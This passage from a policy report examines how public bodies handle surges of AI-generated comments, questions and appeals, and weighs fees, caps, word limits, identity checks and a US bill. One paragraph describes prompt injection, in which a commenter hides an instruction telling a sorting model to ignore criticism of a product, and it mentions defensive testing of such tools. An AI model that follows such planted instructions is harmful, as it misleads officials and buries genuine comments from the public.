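Charlotte Lee, who helped design the suite, complained that members and interest groups can write with AI while the drafting office's lawyers can't use commercial AI tools. A group of the office's staff is now evaluating Microsoft's Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

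The duplicate finder that House of Commons clerks began using in spring 2026 has a similarly limited role. It flags written questions that resemble earlier ones, and a clerk decides what to do. The decision takes some judgement, because an MP may repeat a question if circumstances have changed. Farrah Bhatti told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that duplicates used to be quite hard to spot, and that MPs usually withdraw them once the clerks raise the matter. Mistakes also do little harm. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary conversation, and a missed duplicate means that a department answers the same question twice.

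The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings and bill summaries for Congress, may get more ambitious tools. In March 2026 its parent, the Library of Congress, requested an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to develop models that analyse legislative data for the service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Such a platform could help draft bill summaries, but a summary has no equivalent of the print suite's error message. If it leaves out one clause of a 1,484-page defence bill, readers may not notice, because the rest still reads well. The members most likely to rely on the summary are those without time to read the bill.

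### Has the agency considered the comment?

Some lawyers argue that an agency must consider comments itself, even if a model sorts them well. Aida imagines a housing department that uses AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies, with an employee reviewing each draft. The public might get longer, more tailored replies even if nobody at the department had read the best comments in full.

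Aida also worries that a manager could tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments", and that it would probably do so. An employee given the same order might begin to have doubts while writing.

The usual reply is that senior officials have never read everything themselves. Staff sort and summarise comments for them, and UK departments sometimes pay contractors substantial sums to analyse consultations, as the Incubator for AI notes. Aida also acknowledges that some scholars think officials are often too attached to a proposal by the time comments arrive to engage deeply with them. If so, a model should be compared with the existing process, in which the contractor may be tired and the official may have already decided.

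That is a good defence of using AI to sort comments, but a weaker one of using it to answer them. When a model passes the technician's comment to an engineer, the engineer still has to work out whether the test can detect the chemical. If the model also writes the reply and the engineer only approves it, the agency may publish a confident answer to a question nobody there has looked into.

Judges mostly review an agency's published reasons, so an unanswered objection from the technician would cause the same trouble whether a model or a contractor had missed it. The agency's opponents can also use AI to search the record. Spangher and colleagues' system matches comments to an agency's replies, and a law firm could use a similar one to list the comments that got no reply. With that list, the challengers' lawyers in *Ohio v. EPA* might have found the closest comment long before their reply brief.

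The agency is more open to legal challenge if a model decides which comments people read. A lawyer defending the water rule would have to explain why officials never opened 9,800 of the 10,000 comments, and a low score from the software would be a weak reason. A record of the instructions, the labels and the results of human checks would help. Aida wants agencies to disclose when they use AI in this process, and perhaps which models and prompts. The Department of Transportation would need to take some care in doing so because of its seven-day deletion rule.

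### Writing for the software

Once people know that a model will read their comments first, some will write with the model in mind. Much of this would be harmless or even helpful. A commenter might put the main objection at the top, name the provision it concerns and explain what should change, which would help human readers too.

Using AI to read responses could also give an advantage to people who know how the software works. In the Canadian consultation, Mahajan found that a response's length, its style and how unusual its content was each predicted how well the official summary covered it. Consultants could test drafts on several models until their client's point appeared in every summary. A night nurse commenting on a staffing rule is unlikely to do that. Models may also favour text that reads like their own, as they did in Epoch's tests, so a chatbot's version of her comment might do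 better than her own words.

If officials see themes ranked by how many comments mention them, a campaign can move its argument up the list by sending more comments, each worded differently enough to get past the duplicate filter. Ranking arguments by how much they would change the rule would remove most of the benefit of sending extra comments.

A commenter could also hide an instruction in a document, for example telling the model to ignore all criticism of a product, and the model could follow it as if it came from the official. This attack is called prompt injection, and the Department for Transport is testing its tool against malicious responses of this kind. Officials can also read a random sample of the original comments without seeing the model's labels, then compare their conclusions with the model's. They would probably still miss the technician's comment, but they would have a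 good chance of noticing if a campaign had skewed the results.

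## Limits on submissions and who bears their cost

An institution can reduce the amount of text it receives by charging for submissions, rationing them, limiting their length or checking who sends them. Each of these restores some of the difficulty of submitting that AI removed. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already responded this way in 14 of their 84 suspected AI-driven surges. They expect more governments to do so, because an office can introduce a fee or a cap during a surge, while redesigning a service can take years.

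### Why one limit is rarely enough

The amount of reading that arrives at an office is

people × submissions per person × words per submission

A cap restricts the second number and a word limit restricts the third. Senders can often get round either one by packaging the same text differently. Suppose 1,000 people each want to send four submissions of 2,000 words, and officials read 250 words a minute:

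| Rule | What each person sends | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | Four submissions of 2,000 words | 533 hours |
| One submission per person | One of 8,000 words | 533 hours |
| 500 words per submission | Sixteen of 500 words | 533 hours |
| Both limits | One of 500 words | 33 hours |

The middle rows show the worst case, since some people would cut their text instead of repackaging it. But a cap on the number of letters would still allow a 4,000-page letter to a German social court, and a word limit per question would still allow an MP to split a long question into several short ones.

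Even with both limits, the reading load grows with the number of people who submit. A campaign that recruits 20,000 supporters would create 667 hours of reading. If the office can't tell people apart, one sender can pretend to be all 20,000, so a cap on submissions from the public needs some kind of identity check.

### Fees

A fee for each submission mainly addresses quantitative flooding, because someone who has paid can still attach as many pages as they like. Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which handles appeals over requests for environmental information, charges €50 per appeal. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the office has no evidence of automated appeals but has seen a significant increase in AI-written material in the appeals it receives. We would expect this if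 the fee limits the number of appeals but not their length, although one office without a comparison is weak evidence.

Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues list these fees among the responses that appear effective, but elsewhere say the fees are only under consideration. The case therefore can't show how fees affect the number of requests.

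In the UK vapes consultation, a £1 fee per response would have cost whoever sent the 90,835 bot responses about £91,000. But roughly 16,500 bot responses would have been enough to produce a tie, and a company with a lot at stake could easily afford £16,500. The same fee would probably have put off many of the 27,921 genuine respondents, who had nothing to gain personally.

Fees suit information requests better than comments because the person who pays for a request gets the document. A night nurse whose comment improves a staffing rule for every care home in the country would pay the whole fee and get almost none of the benefit. An agency could waive the fee for people on low incomes, but they would have to fill in another form to apply. It could also refund the fee when a comment raises a material point, but this would lead to arguments about which comments qualify.

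After a surge in objections to municipal property valuations, the Netherlands discouraged bulk filing without charging the public. It stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of request. Householders can still object, but firms have less reason to file for thousands of them. This approach works where someone profits from each submission, which is rare for comments on a proposed rule.

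### Caps per person

Legislatures have the most experience with caps, because they know exactly who their members are. The Hansard Society, drawing partly on evidence from the researcher Ruxandra Serban, reports these limits on written questions:

| Legislature | Limit per member |
| --- | --- |
| UK House of Commons | 20 a day online, no general limit on paper |
| UK House of Lords | 6 a day and 12 a week |
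| Northern Ireland | 5 a day |
| Norway | 2 a week |
| Germany | 4 a month |
| France | 52 a session |
| Canada | 4 awaiting an answer at once |

The ten MPs who asked the most questions in the Commons in the second half of 2025 averaged almost 840 each. Germany's limit would have allowed them 24 each. A quota that tight must hold down numbers, though it doesn't guarantee that members get better answers. McCaffrey found no limit in the Welsh or Irish parliaments, while the Scottish Parliament expects its members to show restraint instead of setting a quota. All three have far fewer members than the Commons.

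Unlike a daily or monthly quota, Canada's rule limits how many questions a member can have pending at once. A member with four pending must wait for the government to answer one before submitting another. That should make members choose carefully, but a government could also reduce the number of questions by answering late.

The Commons tried a much lower limit of five online questions a day for three months and made it permanent in April 2012. Eight months later, after complaints from MPs, the Procedure Committee recommended raising it to 20. That limit has applied since 2013, but it didn't prevent the recent doubling, because few MPs come near it.

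Returning to a limit of five questions a day would reverse only part of the increase. The 20 MPs who asked the most accounted for 35% of the questions in late 2025. If each of them had asked exactly five a day, the daily total would have fallen from 604 to about 490, still far above the earlier average of 296. The rest of the growth came from MPs whom the limit would hardly affect. A lower cap would therefore take many questions from a few MPs, none of them on the government side, and leave the clerks with most of the extra work.

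Caps on one channel also push people towards another. The paper route allows an MP to submit more than 50 questions on a single day when the House is sitting, and this happened 16 times between July 2024 and January 2026.

### Word limits and web forms

In April 2026 the Irish commissioner's office stopped accepting appeals by email, leaving only its web form and the post. According to internal messages that TheStory.ie obtained, staff hoped this would reduce long AI-generated appeals, partly because the form has a word limit. One official was concerned about accuracy as well as time, because appeals could be so long that staff were "at risk of missing something or misinterpreting it".

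Other officials raised doubts. One pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form, but a colleague answered that the form would at least make the actual appeal easier to find. Another thought people could use AI to flood the office through the website instead. A word limit would not affect that, but the €50 fee might.

Staff also worried about appellants who are not "tech savvy" and about the office's duties under equality law. One suggested encouraging people to use the form while keeping the other methods. The office went further, but says its access officer helps people with disabilities and that it is "fully satisfied that the appeal process remains accessible". The office hasn't published figures on the length or number of appeals before and after the change, so there is no good evidence yet on whether the form worked or whom it deterred.

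AI makes word limits fairer because a chatbot can cut 3,000 words to 500 in seconds, which used to take skill. The writer still has to check that the shorter version keeps their main point. Word limits disadvantage people with complicated cases the most.

Word limits fit badly with current US rulemaking because companies use their comments to preserve objections they may later raise in court. If an agency limited comments to ten pages, judges would have to decide whether a company had lost the right to argue any point it left out. An agency could ask for a short summary with an unlimited appendix, but someone would still have to read the whole appendix if an unanswered point in it could lead a court to overturn the rule.

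### Identity checks, blocking and bulk dismissal

The simplest identity check tests only whether the sender is a person. In November 2024 Richard Revesz, then head of the White House's regulatory review office, wrote that Regulations.gov used a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots, and that more checks were coming. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably identify humans, so the test will probably stop fewer bots than people who lose patience with it.

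A stronger check ties each submission to a verified identity. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments build digital identity into their most exposed services, because software can then enforce a cap automatically and fill in details the state already holds. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, but its quality varies a lot. Verification addresses large numbers of submissions from fake people, but not long submissions or large numbers of honest ones.

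It can also shut out people with good reason to stay anonymous. An employee may know that their company is breaking a safety rule, and a non-citizen may want to comment on the Census Bureau's proposal about whom to count. Officials could allow anonymous comments and apply the cap only to verified senders, but then anyone could avoid the cap by commenting anonymously.

The Administrative Conference recommended a lighter approach in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. Agencies would let people report comments that someone else submitted in their name and ask to have them removed. This puts no burden on commenters, but it helps only if the victims find out that their names were used.

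During consultations on Japan's energy plan, the authorities blocked submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This is quick, but it can block innocent people, since everyone in an office or university may share one address, and a sender with many addresses can keep submitting. Officials in both Japan and Germany, where the consultations were on the environmental impact of projects, also dismissed responses in batches. This deals with both kinds of flooding because nobody has to read the text in detail.

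Schmitz and colleagues say these measures appear effective, in the sense that the services coped. To find out what the services missed as a result, officials would need a different test, such as drawing 200 of the dismissed responses at random and counting how many made a point that no accepted response had made. A US agency would take a serious legal risk by dismissing comments this way, because it must consider what people submit.

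Some problems can be fixed without making it harder to comment. The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, fixed the site's inflated totals by removing one question from the comment form on 4 September 2026, as Marcum and Haddad worked out from archived copies of the site. It relabelled the count six days later.

### What H.R. 9643 would do

Congress's current proposal on the subject is H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced it in July. It would require agencies to do several things:

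- Verify "to the greatest extent possible", when someone submits a comment electronically, that the sender is a human being.
- Work out, where practicable, which comments belong to a mass comment campaign, and label the public copies.
- Adopt and publish a policy on how they post and consider mass comments and computer-generated ones.

The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days of the bill becoming law, and agencies would have a year to adopt their policies. The Government Accountability Office would report within two years on how to identify computer-generated comments, how common they are and what effect they have. So an agency might have to decide how to treat these comments a year before it got advice on recognising them.

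The bill defines a comment as computer-generated if software primarily produced its substance. But the check at submission concerns the sender, so someone who pastes in a chatbot's letter and submits it would pass without having to mention the chatbot. The label for mass comments covers only organised submissions of "identical, or substantively identical" text. If 40,000 cryptocurrency owners each independently asked a chatbot for an objection, their comments would probably get no label, although officials would still have to read them.

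The original version of the bill would have let agencies post a single sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. James Comer, the committee's chairman, offered the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which drops that option. Neither version changes how agencies consider mass comments, and both describe them as "a vital part of the regulatory process". The bill would help officials sort what they receive, but it wouldn't limit the number or length of comments.

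The House Oversight Committee approved an amended bill on 22 July 2026. In the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said that the text had changed to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". The vote was 24 to 19, and Legis1, which tracks Congress, records that every Republican who voted supported the bill and every Democrat who voted opposed it. The committee vote is the latest action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

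Agencies may get advice sooner from the Administrative Conference, which published a request for information on 26 October about how agencies process comments. Responses are due by 28 December 2026, according to PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), the project is meant to produce a formal recommendation, which would not bind agencies.

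### Asking people to disclose AI

An agency could go further than H.R. 9643 and require commenters to disclose that they used AI. The purpose would be to restore some of the information that readers used to get from the visible effort behind a comment. The requirement would not make comments fewer or shorter unless it discouraged people from commenting.

Only honest people would admit to using AI. If AI wrote 30 of every 100 comments and half of those senders admitted it, 15 of the 85 comments without a label, or nearly 18%, would still be AI-written. Officials can't reliably check the answers, and they couldn't do much with a truthful one because they have to consider AI-written comments too.

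A rule requiring people to disclose AI use could make readers worse at judging comments if they discounted the labelled ones. Someone writing in a second language might use a chatbot to explain a real problem, disclose that, and get less attention than a lobbyist who used one without saying so. It would probably be more useful to ask who organised or paid for a comment and which of its factual claims the sender has checked. People can lie about those too, but the answers would help an official decide what to verify.

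### Sorting requests by the service they need

The House drafting office can't turn members away, so it sorts their requests. Burke describes the "formatting only" track as a way to reserve legal expertise for clients who want it. The track partly addresses qualitative flooding, because no lawyer has to work out what a long AI draft means, but it doesn't make the draft any shorter. Burke's 2025 testimony included no figures on how many clients had chosen the track or how much time it had saved.

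No member loses access under this system. The burden falls on whoever reads the bill next, who may assume from its professional appearance that a lawyer checked it. Members who don't know what is wrong with their draft may also be the most likely to choose formatting alone. A first-page notice that the bill had no legal review would address the first problem. The House could address the second by requiring a full review before a committee amends or approves the bill.

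Moving the check to that point could save lawyers much of this work. At six hours per bill, they would need 3,600 hours to review 600 bills but only 120 to review the 20 that a committee takes up. The saving is smaller in practice because early legal advice improves some ideas and stops others, and because a review just before a vote leaves little time to fix problems. Floor amendments would need a separate rule because members file many of them at short notice.

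### The case for more reviewers

Hiring more staff is the obvious way to cope with both kinds of flooding without shutting anybody out. It can also be cheap compared with the decisions at stake. The House drafting office asked for $18.4 million for the 2026 fiscal year, so increasing its budget by a tenth would cost less than $2 million, and one faulty tax provision could easily cost the government more than that.

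Offices can also assign staff more sensibly. Burke hoped to create a "floater team" of two or three attorneys whom the office could reassign each week to the subject with the worst backlog, but only after it had filled its most urgent vacancies. New reviewers take up experts' time before they save any, as the office's training bottleneck shows.

Nick Beech's manager once considered 30 questions per clerk per day a decent pace. At that pace, the Commons would need 20 clerks to handle 604 questions in a day. At the current pace of 130, it needs fewer than five. Hiring 15 more might restore the old level of checking, but it wouldn't give government departments any more people to write answers. The House's administration told another committee that allowing unlimited paper questions puts pressure on the Table Office and affects "the timing and quality of answers".

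More capacity to answer questions can also lead to more questions. MPs told the Procedure Committee that they use written questions because the alternatives are slower, so faster and fuller answers would give them reason to ask more. That would be good if the extra questions were useful, but the House couldn't count on new staff to clear the backlog permanently.

### Equal access and limited reading time

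People who put access first object that friction screens people by money and confidence. Schmitz and colleagues argue that fees and in-person appointments most deter poorer and less digitally skilled people, and may not deter a determined adversary at all. They fear that governments will keep using such measures because nothing else is ready when a surge arrives, and they want officials to find out in advance which services are exposed and which remedies are legal.

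People who put review capacity first reply that a published limit for everyone is fairer than no limit, because officials without one still ration their attention, only less openly. If they have 100 hours to read text that would take 1,000, they skim it or start with the senders they know. Wagner's account of small groups losing out in pollution rules illustrates the danger.

Both sides have a point, because different limits burden different people. Fees are hardest on people with little money, and identity checks are hardest on people who have reason to fear being identified. A length limit mainly restrains those with the resources to write a lot. Twenty pages would be plenty for the night nurse, who has one point to make about staff cover on the wards, while the care home chain's lawyers would have to choose their best arguments. The chain could still get its trade association and a few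 friendly consultants to send 20 pages each, and to stop that, officials would have to find out who was paying them.
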